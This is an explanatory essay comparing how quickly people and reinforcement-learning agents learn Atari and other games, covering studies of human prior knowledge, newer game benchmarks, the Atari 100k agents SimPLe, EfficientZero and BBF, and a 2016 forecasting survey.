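In their first game, beginners without help scored about the same as DQN's average of 328 after 38 days of training. Those who read the manual first scored five times as high. Those who first watched someone else play scored three times as high, about the same improvement as from five minutes of ordinary practice.

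Tsividis and colleagues conclude that players build a mental model of how the game works. Both the video and the manual helped players. They might simply have copied what they saw in the video, but the manual offered no moves to copy. The inference is reasonable, although the manual also explained the goal of the game, which would help almost any learner that could read. DQN could not use such information. Mnih and colleagues do not mention whether the 2015 tester read the manuals.

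Blurring the objects made no significant difference, which Tsividis and colleagues take as evidence that knowing what a bird or a fish is hardly helps a beginner. They point out that birds in Frostbite push the player around, which players wouldn't expect from real birds. But the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The two confidence intervals imply that blurring could have lowered the average score by as much as 215 points (60% of the normal score) or raised it by as much as 337 points.

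### When the screen stops making sense

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) found in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* that visual knowledge matters a great deal. They built a platform game resembling Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player must collect a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and enemies. They then changed how the game looked but kept its layout and rules the same, except in one version with different ladder controls. A different group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

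| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects shown as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As well as confusing empty space, no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
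| Objects hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual clues hidden | 20 | 40 |

Hiding all the visual clues made people about 11 times slower. The true figure is probably higher, because many players gave up on that version and the researchers had to more than double the pay. Some of those who finished said they managed it only by memorising the game.

People also used these clues to decide where to go first. In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of 120 players reached the key first.

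To check whether the altered versions of the game were simply harder to see, Dubey and colleagues trained an agent on a smaller version. It received a bonus for exploring situations it could not predict. Its learning time did not change significantly when the objects lost their meaning, when decoys hid them or when empty space looked solid. It took nearly twice as long to learn when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its network applies the same visual filters everywhere on the screen.

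The Frostbite and platform-game results are consistent because the experiments removed different information. In the blurred version of Frostbite, players could still see separate objects and clearly recognise the ice floes, water and igloo. The closest platform-game version is the one with plain blocks, which took players 2.5 minutes longer. Dubey and colleagues found much larger effects when players could no longer tell where the objects were or which things were alike, but the Frostbite experiment did not test those changes.

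The games also differ in what knowledge helps. Frostbite gives points for every white floe, so a player soon gets feedback on what works. The platform game gives no reward until the end, but someone who recognises a key and a door can guess the whole plan. Knowing what an object represents therefore helps most when the game follows convention and gives little feedback. More general assumptions, such as that distinct objects are worth investigating and that similar ones behave alike, seem to help in both games.

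*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) supports this explanation with a larger study. In it, 300 people played 90 simple games in which every object was a plain coloured block. Twenty people played each game, and the colours were assigned at random so that red could not hint at danger. Players typically learned a game within a few minutes, or several hundred actions. They could not tell from a block's appearance what it represented, but they could still see separate objects and recognise two of the same kind.

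Prior knowledge can also hurt performance. Dubey and colleagues made a small game with a robot, a princess and several invisible rewards. People assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent moving at random collected almost four times as much reward as people did.

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues found in *Human-level but not human-like* that people solved a game much faster when the screen showed only their own position than when the visuals prevented them from using what they already knew. A learning agent also solved the game faster when it received only its own position, because it didn't have to learn to interpret the rest of the picture.

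### What counts as experience

A reviewer of Lake and colleagues' paper objected that people and DQN were solving different tasks. A person has spent years solving related problems before playing Frostbite, while DQN starts with no experience. Some researchers would also count evolution as a very long period of training that prepared the brain before birth.

Lake and colleagues agreed that people have a much richer starting point and said this was their point. They argued that a machine meant to learn like a person should also begin with some understanding of objects, physics and other people's goals, but they took no position on how much of this is inborn. Because their argument is about what to build, the objection does not refute it, but it does refute the simpler claim that DQN's extra hours measure how much less efficiently it learned from what it saw.

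Counting a lifetime would reverse the comparison. Suppose the tester was 20 years old and had been awake for 16 hours a day:

20 × 365 × 16 = 116,800 hours

That is 126 times DQN's training on one game and 2.6 times its training on all 49. But most of those hours had little to do with Atari, and nobody knows how many hours of catching balls teach as much about Breakout as one hour of playing it. Those 20 years prepared the tester for thousands of other activities too, so counting all of them toward one game would be as arbitrary as counting none.

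The hours of practice measure how much new play a person or program needs before it can do a particular job, which matters to someone deciding whether to train an agent. Researchers cannot tell from those hours whether the brain has a better learning method, because people start with a lifetime of experience, which the lifetime count includes. To separate method from knowledge, they have to change what the learner knows or compare learners at the same stage.

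Tsividis and colleagues (2017) conceded that their comparisons with agents after 46 and 115 hours were "unfair", because people start with a working visual system and the network has to learn one. For three games, they therefore compared how fast people and agents improved from the same score, reasoning that an agent already playing fairly well must already have a working visual system. They could not do this for Venture, because people passed the relevant agent scores too quickly.

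In their learning curves, the agent needed about another 69 hours to get from its score after 10 million frames to its score after 25 million. People passed both scores within a few minutes. If they took five minutes, they covered that range roughly 800 times as fast.

Comparing people and agents at the same score removes only part of the human head start. A person with 500 points in Frostbite may already suspect that the igloo needs finishing, while a network with 500 points may have learned only to jump on white floes. The human learning rates also come from curves of the best score so far, which cannot fall. The comparison makes it unlikely that learning to see was the agent's only disadvantage, but it does not isolate the effect of the learning method.

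Other experiments estimate how much prior knowledge helps by changing a game so that some of it no longer applies. In a simple version of Dubey and colleagues' platform game, people needed about 3,000 actions and the learning agent needed about 4 million. When the objects and surfaces lost their familiar appearance, people needed about 6,500 actions and the agent still needed about 4 million, so the gap fell from about 1,300-fold to 600-fold. In the larger game, people without any of the visual clues still finished in about 20 minutes, while the game was too big for the learning agents of the time to solve. These people still had considerable prior knowledge, including how gravity and arrow keys work and that games have goals.

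Researchers can also give a program some of the missing knowledge. In the 2021 study, Tsividis and colleagues built EMPA, a program with the built-in assumptions that the world consists of different kinds of objects and that contact between them has regular effects. It tests guesses about the rules and uses the most likely guesses to plan its moves. Its learning efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's in 79 of the 90 games. Double DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient in 22.

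EMPA had considerable help, because it received a list of objects instead of a picture and looked for rules in the same formal language that the designers had used to write the games. The result shows that assumptions that fit the game are enough for fast learning, but not how a program could acquire them. Tsividis and colleagues say they included Double DQN only to measure how valuable such knowledge could be, and add that Double DQN was not designed to learn as quickly as possible.

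Lake and colleagues doubted that ordinary networks could acquire this kind of knowledge just by training on more tasks. They cite a network that learned 13 Atari games by imitating expert networks, with about 18.5 hours of play on each. On a new game, it could then reach in 5 to 9 hours a score that had previously taken 19 to 23 hours. The earlier training helped, but people could still reach those scores in minutes.

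### New games on the same interface

Two benchmarks from 2026 avoid some of the problems of the Atari comparison by having people and agents play the same new games. *PlayTrain* (Truong, Ying and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write small browser games and trained agents on the same files that people played. Twenty people played eight of these games for 100 seconds each, after being told only the controls. All the people and agents played the same levels.

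The agents learned from scratch with one of two standard methods, PPO or IMPALA. In six of the eight games, at least one method reached the human average. The table converts the reported training steps to hours, assuming the usual browser speed of 60 steps a second.

| Game | Training needed to match the human average | Game time | Multiple of 100 seconds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flappy Bird | 1 million steps, with PPO | 4.6 hours | 167 |
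| CoinRun | 81 million steps, with IMPALA | 15.6 days | 13,500 |
| CaveFlyer | not reached | – | – |
| VVVVVV | not reached | – | – |

The amount of play needed depends heavily on the game and the learning method. Only PPO learned Flappy Bird and only IMPALA matched people on CoinRun, so a study of only one agent could have given a very different impression.

These comparisons do not control for prior knowledge. Breakout, Asteroids and Flappy Bird are famous, so some of the 20 players had probably seen them before. The instructions to the language model also recommended red for danger and green for things to collect, a convention that a person can guess but an untrained network cannot. But the human average includes each player's first clumsy attempts, so 100 seconds is a low standard. The benchmark is useful because it removes differences in levels and rules. Truong and colleagues present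 the human test as an illustration and leave more thorough comparisons for later.

Like people, language models start a new game with extensive knowledge, which changes the dispute over experience. In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models on games with plain coloured objects, similar to those in the 2021 study. The 32 human players learned the games in a brain scanner. The models received each object's position and colour as text and kept a record of the game so far, but their weights did not change.

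Most of the models needed about as many steps as people to win a level for the first time, while ordinary learning agents needed orders of magnitude more. But people solved 75% of the levels, compared with 65% for the most successful model. People also made better use of what they had just learned. After winning a level once, they typically needed 32 steps to win it again, while the models needed 45 to 88. Some smaller models repeated their first winning route even after describing a shorter one.

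Botos and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot control for what the models learned in training. The prompt also described such games in general terms and gave hints about discovering rules. Even so, Lake and colleagues' doubt about large-scale training now looks too strong, because networks with enormous and sufficiently varied earlier training can learn some new games in about as many steps as a person.

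Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learn2Play Bench*, tried to make that earlier training less useful. They designed 20 text games with hidden rules that often contradict common sense. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to a promotion and hard work does not. Between 21 and 30 college students played each game through the same interface as the agents. Most games allowed five attempts and the hardest allowed ten.

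The table shows each score as a percentage of the game's reference score, which is usually the highest possible. Claude Code and OpenCode are software packages that let a language model keep notes and run programs.

| Player | Best attempt | Average over all attempts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 |
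| Claude Opus 5 in OpenCode | 74.5 | 53.8 |
| Average of all students | 43.6 | 31.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 |

Li and colleagues correctly emphasise that the top human players had higher peak scores than any agent. But they picked the best of more than 20 students separately for each game, so the 84.3 is not any one person's score. The agents' figures are averages over three runs, with no such selection. The best agents scored far higher than the average student.

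The students also faced restrictions that the agents did not. They could not use code, while Claude Opus 5 wrote a program to work out the hidden rules of a game called Model Auditor. Some students seem to have lost interest or confidence. One of the two top scorers in that game made 40 test moves in the first attempt, 17 in each of the next two, one in the fourth and none in the last.

One of the benchmark's control tests helps separate prior knowledge from learning. Li and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 in a simpler setup that erased its memory after every attempt, and its scores fell slightly from early attempts to later ones. With a full record of earlier attempts, its scores rose by 11.4 points, so the model was learning from play. Even without that record, its best attempts averaged 53.4, about ten points above the average student, who could remember every earlier attempt.

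## Agents limited to two hours of play

DQN and its best-known successors practised each game hundreds or thousands of times as long as the human tester. Since 2019, researchers have also studied how well an agent can play after only about two hours of practice. Their standard test, Atari 100k, allows 100,000 decisions in each of 26 games. Each decision lasts four frames, so the limit is 400,000 frames, or 1 hour and 51 minutes of play. The best agents under this limit beat the human average in about half of the 26 games.

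### The budget and the 26 games

The test comes from Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*, who wanted agents to learn more like people, who can pick up these games in minutes. Their agent, SimPLe, collected 6,400 decisions' worth of random play and then another 6,400 in each of 15 rounds of training:

6,400 × 16 = 102,400 decisions = 409,600 frames = 114 minutes

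Later researchers rounded this to 100,000 decisions. Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023) point out in *Bigger, Better, Faster* that this budget matches the practice time of the 2015 human tester.

The two-hour limit closely matches the 2015 tester's practice time, but papers on Atari 100k usually take their human averages from the dueling table, as *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (2022) and *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) both state. Those averages probably come from longer test games, and it is unclear how much the player had practised by then. The choice of average can change whether an agent beats the human score. In Assault, an agent with 1,263 points beats the dueling table's 742 but not the 2015 tester's 1,496.

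Kaiser and colleagues list results for 36 games but kept only 26 for the final comparison. They chose games in which either SimPLe or Rainbow, the improved version of DQN, did better than random play within 100,000 decisions. This is sensible for comparing two learning methods, because games in which both fail don't help to rank them, but it makes the set easier than Atari as a whole. One of the ten games they left out was Gravitar, where SimPLe's main versions scored less than random play. Montezuma's Revenge, Venture, Pitfall and Skiing, which are all hard for learning agents, were not among the 36.

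*Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) describes the 26 games as not requiring advanced exploration or memory, but one of them, Private Eye, is a hard-exploration game. The two best-known agents on the benchmark average fewer than 100 points there, against 69,571 for the human.

### Practising inside a predicted game

SimPLe supplements its two hours of real play with practice in a learned copy of the game. It trains a network to predict the next screen and the reward from the last four screens and an action. It then practises in this predicted game, collects new experience in the real one, and uses it to improve the predictions. Small errors build up over a long prediction, so SimPLe restarts the predicted game from a stored real screen every 50 decisions.

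The agent made 15.2 million decisions in the predicted game, equivalent to 281 hours of play. Predicting a step took about 32 ms on a GPU, while a step in the real emulator took 0.4 ms. Generating all the predicted play would therefore take about 135 hours on one GPU, excluding the time spent learning from it.

Some prediction errors did little harm. In Pong, the ball occasionally split in two, but the agent still learned to play. In Atlantis and Battle Zone, however, the bullets were so small that they tended to vanish from the predicted screens.

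SimPLe is usually reported to have a mean human-normalised score of 44% and a median of 14%, and it beat the human average only in Crazy Climber and Krull. A comparison with Kaiser and colleagues' detailed results shows that these figures are slightly generous, because they are based on the better of two versions of SimPLe for each game.

Agents also didn't need a learned copy of the game to play at this level. *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency* (2020) retuned Rainbow for a small budget and got a median of 20%, compared with 10% for SimPLe. Kaiser and colleagues had tuned their version of Rainbow for a million decisions, ten times the budget of the test. In their revised paper, they acknowledge that retuned versions of Rainbow match SimPLe, with each ahead in 13 games.

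### Planning ahead with EfficientZero

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, introduced EfficientZero, the first agent to pass the human average on both mean and median with two hours of play. It is a version of MuZero, the DeepMind agent that plans with a learned model. Unlike SimPLe, it does not predict whole screens. It works as follows:

1. A network condenses the latest screens into a set of numbers that describes the situation.
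2. A second network takes this description and a possible action, and predicts the next description and the reward.
3. Before each move, the agent uses these predictions to try out 50 possible continuations, spending more of them on actions that look promising.
4. The agent favours the actions that the search explored most, and trains its network to prefer the same actions when it next meets a similar situation.

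The search can find a better move than the network would have chosen alone, and the network learns from that move without further play.

MuZero did badly with so little data, with a mean human-normalised score of 56% and a median of 23%. Ye and colleagues made three changes to it, the most important of which gives the model more to learn from. The agent predicts a description of what will follow an action, compares it with the description it produces from the real next screen, and adjusts the model to bring the two closer. This comparison involves hundreds of numbers at every step, whereas a reward is a single number that is often zero.

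The second change is to predict the total reward over the next few steps instead of the reward at each one. In Pong, it is easy to see that a paddle that stays still will miss the ball, but hard to say exactly when the player will lose the point. The third change is to rely less on the rewards in old recordings, because the agent played worse then than it does now. EfficientZero uses fewer of those rewards and runs a new search to estimate the rest.

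| Version | Mean | Median |
|---|---:|---:|
| EfficientZero | 194% | 109% |
| Without comparing predicted and real descriptions | 88% | 34% |
| Without predicting total reward | 148% | 55% |
| Without the correction for old recordings | 148% | 84% |
| MuZero | 56% | 23% |

EfficientZero beat the human average in 14 of the 26 games. Its median rises slightly, to 112%, when calculated with the Q\*bert average from the paper's appendix, which is the correct mean of the three training runs. EfficientZero's training took seven hours on four GPUs. On the same games, DQN has a mean of 220% and a median of 96% after 500 times as much play.

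The mean depends heavily on Breakout, which accounts for 28% of the sum. Results also varied a lot between runs. In Asterix, the three runs averaged 15,031, 18,422 and 43,220 points.

An agent can play a game well even when its learned model of the game is inaccurate. Lu and colleagues took the finished models from five other agents and trained new players entirely inside them. In Pong, DIAMOND won by 19.7 points on average, but a new player trained in its model lost by 9.6. In the predicted games, balls vanished or bounced in impossible ways. Lu and colleagues suggest that such a model may work mainly by producing variations on the agent's recent experience, which helps only while new experience keeps correcting the model. They did not test EfficientZero, whose model has a different design.

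### Relearning from the same recordings with BBF

Schwarzer and colleagues reached a similar level without planning. Their agent, BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster"), estimates the value of each action, as DQN does, and picks the action with the highest estimate. Its gains come from how it trains. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, ranks the larger network as BBF's most important change, followed by more frequent updates and then periodic resets.

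BBF's network has 15 image-processing layers, compared with DQN's three, and its layers are four times as wide as those in the design it is based on. BBF updates its network eight times per decision, while DQN updates once every four decisions. Each update uses 32 records, so BBF uses each record about 256 times on average, compared with eight for DQN.

So much repetition would normally make a network fit its early experience too closely and stop learning well from new experience. BBF counters this by partly erasing the network every 40,000 updates:

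40,000 / 8 = 5,000 decisions = 5.6 minutes of play

At each reset, BBF gives the final layers new random weights and moves the weights of the picture-processing layers halfway towards random ones. It keeps all its recordings of play, so the network can quickly relearn what it lost. Training amounts to about 20 rounds of learning, each from a larger and more varied set of recordings.

After each reset, BBF first learns from the rewards over the next ten decisions and gradually shortens this span to three. The longer span spreads information about rewards faster, but the shorter one eventually gives more accurate estimates. Over the same period, BBF also gives more weight to distant rewards. At first, a reward about two seconds away has 37% of its full weight, and later a reward 22 seconds away has that weight. Like EfficientZero, BBF learns to predict its own representations of future screens,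 but BBF uses the predictions only to improve those representations, not to plan.

A larger network does not help without these measures. When Schwarzer and colleagues enlarged the network of SR-SPR, the agent on which BBF is based, its performance collapsed.

BBF's interquartile mean (IQM) was 104.5%, compared with 102% for EfficientZero. The difference is too small to rank them, especially since EfficientZero had three runs per game and BBF had 50. BBF used much less compute, needing half of an A100 GPU (a data-centre chip) for ten hours.

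The table compares the three agents with fully trained DQN, using the dueling table's human averages throughout.

| Game | SimPLe, 2 hours | EfficientZero, 2 hours | BBF, 2 hours | DQN, 926 hours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Breakout | 51% | 1,432% | 1,281% | 1,387% |
| Asterix | 11% | 306% | 45% | 70% |
| Kangaroo | 9% | 23% | 220% | 224% |
| Pong | 95% | 116% | 106% | 112% |
| Frostbite | 4% | 5% | 54% | 6% |
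| Ms. Pac-Man | 18% | 15% | 26% | 30% |
| Seaquest | 1.5% | 2.5% | 2.8% | 12% |
| Private Eye | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.02% | 2.5% |

BBF beat the human average in 12 games and EfficientZero in 14, but BBF had a human-normalised score below 10% in only two games, compared with six for EfficientZero. The optimality gap, or average shortfall from 100%, was 34% for BBF and 37% for EfficientZero. By this measure, neither agent is close to human level across the whole set. The agent MEME passed the human average in all 57 games of the larger benchmark, but it needed 975 times as many frames as Atari 100k allows.

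### Results up to 2026

Scores have risen only modestly since EfficientZero. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended its planning method to robot control and other tasks with continuous movements, and improved its Atari results. The agent in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (August 2026) has the highest IQM in the table below. It combines the estimates of several networks and resets parts of them when a few weights grow abnormally large. Its IQM is only 2.5 points higher than BBF's, its mean is lower, and the paper's results table leaves out both versions of EfficientZero.

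| Agent | Mean | Median | IQM | Games above the human average | Computation per game |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| SimPLe (2019) | 44% | 14% | – | 2 | 15.2 million simulated decisions |
| EfficientZero (2021) | 194% | 112% | 102% | 14 | 4 GPUs for 7 hours |
| IRIS (2022) | 105% | 29% | 50% | 10 | half an A100 for a week |
| BBF (2023) | 225% | 92% | 104.5% | 12 | half an A100 for 10 hours |
| EfficientZero V2 (2024) | 243% | 129% | – | – | – |
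| Several networks with resets (August 2026) | 180% | 104.5% | 107% | 14 | – |

The choice of summary statistic changes how IRIS, the agent from *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models*, compares with humans. The paper reports a "superhuman" mean human-normalised score of 105%, but the agent's interquartile mean (IQM) is 50%. The paper counts ten games in which IRIS outperforms humans, including Pong, where its average score equals the human's to one decimal place.

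In November 2026, Feigenbaum and colleagues tested whether more computation could improve BBF. They trained five BBF networks together and averaged their estimates, which reduces random errors. To save time, they used two updates per decision instead of eight. The IQM rose from 84% for ordinary BBF to 96%, but training took about eight times as many GPU-hours. A single network of similar total size took 14 times as many GPU-hours as BBF and scored 72%.

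Newer agents do not always do better, because many researchers are looking for one method that works on many kinds of task. *NASDAQ* (2026) compares five such agents and older baselines at 100,000 decisions. They averaged between 10 and 18 points in Breakout, where BBF averaged 371.

### What equal playing time leaves unequal

Ye and colleagues called their result "super-human performance", and Schwarzer and colleagues put "human-level efficiency" in their title. Both claims rest on the fact that the agents and the human had the same amount of game time. But they differed in several other ways, not all of which favoured the agents.

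BBF needs more than five hours of processing for each hour of play. This matters to someone paying for the hardware, but it is not a good objection to a claim about sample efficiency, which concerns how much experience a learner needs. BBF also makes far fewer updates than DQN, 800,000 compared with 12.5 million, although DQN's network was much smaller.

These agents became efficient by reusing their recordings. BBF goes over each moment 256 times and EfficientZero about 300 times, while SimPLe adds 281 hours of imaginary play. This reuse is better regarded as part of the learning method than as extra practice because, as with DQN's reuse of its recordings, all their information about the game still comes from the same hours of play.

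Tuning is a more serious problem. An agent gets two hours per game in the final test, but its designers may have run thousands of earlier tests on the same 26 games. One of Schwarzer and colleagues' comparisons used 15 runs per game for each version of BBF:

15 × 26 × 1.85 hours = 722 hours of play per version

None of that experience goes into the final network, but it does affect the choice of network size, reset schedule and other settings, and the human tester had no equivalent. The best way to check whether this tuning explains the results is to try the finished agent on games its designers did not use. Schwarzer and colleagues tested BBF on 29 other Atari games and found that its design choices generally helped even more there. BBF scored considerably lower on these games than on the original 26, but so did DQN, whose designers had never used Atari 100k. On both sets, BBF roughly matched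 a DQN agent that had played 500 times as much. This is good evidence that BBF's efficiency is not just a result of tuning, although the claim of human-level scores applies only to the original 26 games, which are easier.

The emulator also pauses while the agent chooses a move, so EfficientZero can examine 50 continuations each time, while a person has to keep up with a running game. This weakens the claim that the agent plays as well as a person under the same conditions, but it has less to do with how much experience the agent needs. BBF does no search, and a version that uses less compute, with two updates per decision, can train on 40,000 decisions, or 44 minutes of play, in about an hour on half an A100. A faster chip might therefore let it learn during live play, though it would still react faster than a person. Atari 100k also omits sticky actions, which prevent agents from relying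 on memorised sequences of moves, but adding them made no significant difference to BBF's performance.

Human players have the advantage of prior knowledge, since EfficientZero and BBF began with random weights, as DQN did. Matching the human score in the same playing time from that starting point is impressive, and it weakens the old argument that neural networks inevitably need hundreds of hours of play.

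However, the tester's two hours do not show how quickly people learn. Beginners in Frostbite averaged 356 points in their first game, while after two hours EfficientZero averaged 296 and BBF averaged 2,385. A test at a single point can show that an agent has caught up with people by then, but not that it learned as quickly as they did. The results support a narrower claim than human-level efficiency: after about two hours of play, the best agents outscore the human average in roughly half of a set of games that researchers chose partly because agents could learn them.

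### The Atari questions in a 2016 survey

Forecasters have used the same comparison to measure AI progress. In 2016, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed 352 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Each answered a random selection of questions. Some of the questions were about when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks, two of which involved Atari.

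The first task was to "outperform professional game testers on all Atari games using no game-specific knowledge". The question included Frostbite as an example of a game on which DQN had performed poorly. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year, whether or not it chose to. The median answers were a 10% chance by 2021 and a 50% chance by 2026.

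Agent57 passed the human average in all 57 benchmark games in 2020. Grace (2020), writing for AI Impacts in *Atari early*, said this probably settled the survey question. If so, the milestone came before the year by which the median respondent had given it only a 10% chance. Only 19 or 20 people answered each version of the question, and their answers about the more distant future were inconsistent. Respondents who named a year for a given probability put a 90% chance on the milestone within 15 years, while those who named a probability for a given year put a 60% chance on it within 20 years.

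Grace considered whether the opponents were really professional testers, whether Agent57 had game-specific knowledge, and whether 57 games could represent all Atari games. She had little difficulty with the first two questions. The survey asked about testers, so the much higher world records do not matter here. It also set no limit on training time, so Agent57's decades of play do not matter either.

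The forecast's requirement of "all" games is harder to meet, because hundreds of games came out for the console. Grace's answer was that Bellemare and colleagues had picked 50 of the benchmark games at random from 123 suitable ones. If Agent57's method would fail on six of the 123, the chance that a random 50 would include none of those six is about 4%. Success on all 50 therefore supports her, since it suggests that the method would fail on at most five of the 123. But researchers had spent eight years improving agents on these 50 games, so the true number could be higher. The forecast is best regarded as met for the benchmark and probably for most other Atari 2600 games, though nobody has shown it for all of them.

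The second task was for an AI to outperform human novices on half of all Atari games after just 20 minutes of practice, again without game-specific knowledge. Respondents read that DQN beat professional testers on 47% of games, which matches its 23 wins out of 49, but only after hundreds of hours of practice. In one version of the question, the median answer was a 50% chance of success within five years, or by 2021. In another, respondents gave a 25% chance that it would take at least 20 years.

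Twenty minutes allows less than a fifth of the Atari 100k budget:

20 × 60 × 60 = 72,000 frames

72,000 / 4 = 18,000 decisions

When EfficientZero appeared in 2021, an estimate in an online discussion put its score after 20 minutes at about 30% of the tester's, assuming steady improvement up to its final mean of 190%. That might be enough to beat a novice, but the task is about the number of games won, and the mean is a poor guide to that because Breakout raises it so much. Improvement may not be steady either. Kaiser and colleagues described SimPLe's results after 20,000 decisions as poor, but its results after 50,000 were almost as good as those after 100,000. BBF performed better after 50,000 decisions than most other recent agents did after 100,000, but 50,000 decisions is still 56 minutes of play.

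The survey does not appear to have defined a novice's performance, and the result could depend on the definition. In Frostbite, beginners' best scores after 15 minutes were about 12 times the average of their first games, so an agent could beat a novice's first game and still lose to the same novice 15 minutes later. A language model that had read guides to these games would raise a different problem, because it would have game-specific knowledge.

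No published result appears to show that an agent has met this milestone, although BBF or one of its successors might already be able to. At the speed Schwarzer and colleagues report for the version of BBF with two updates per decision, 18,000 decisions take about 27 minutes on half an A100, so one run on each of 57 games would take roughly a day. Testing the humans would take longer, since twenty novices playing every game for 20 minutes would need 380 hours in total.
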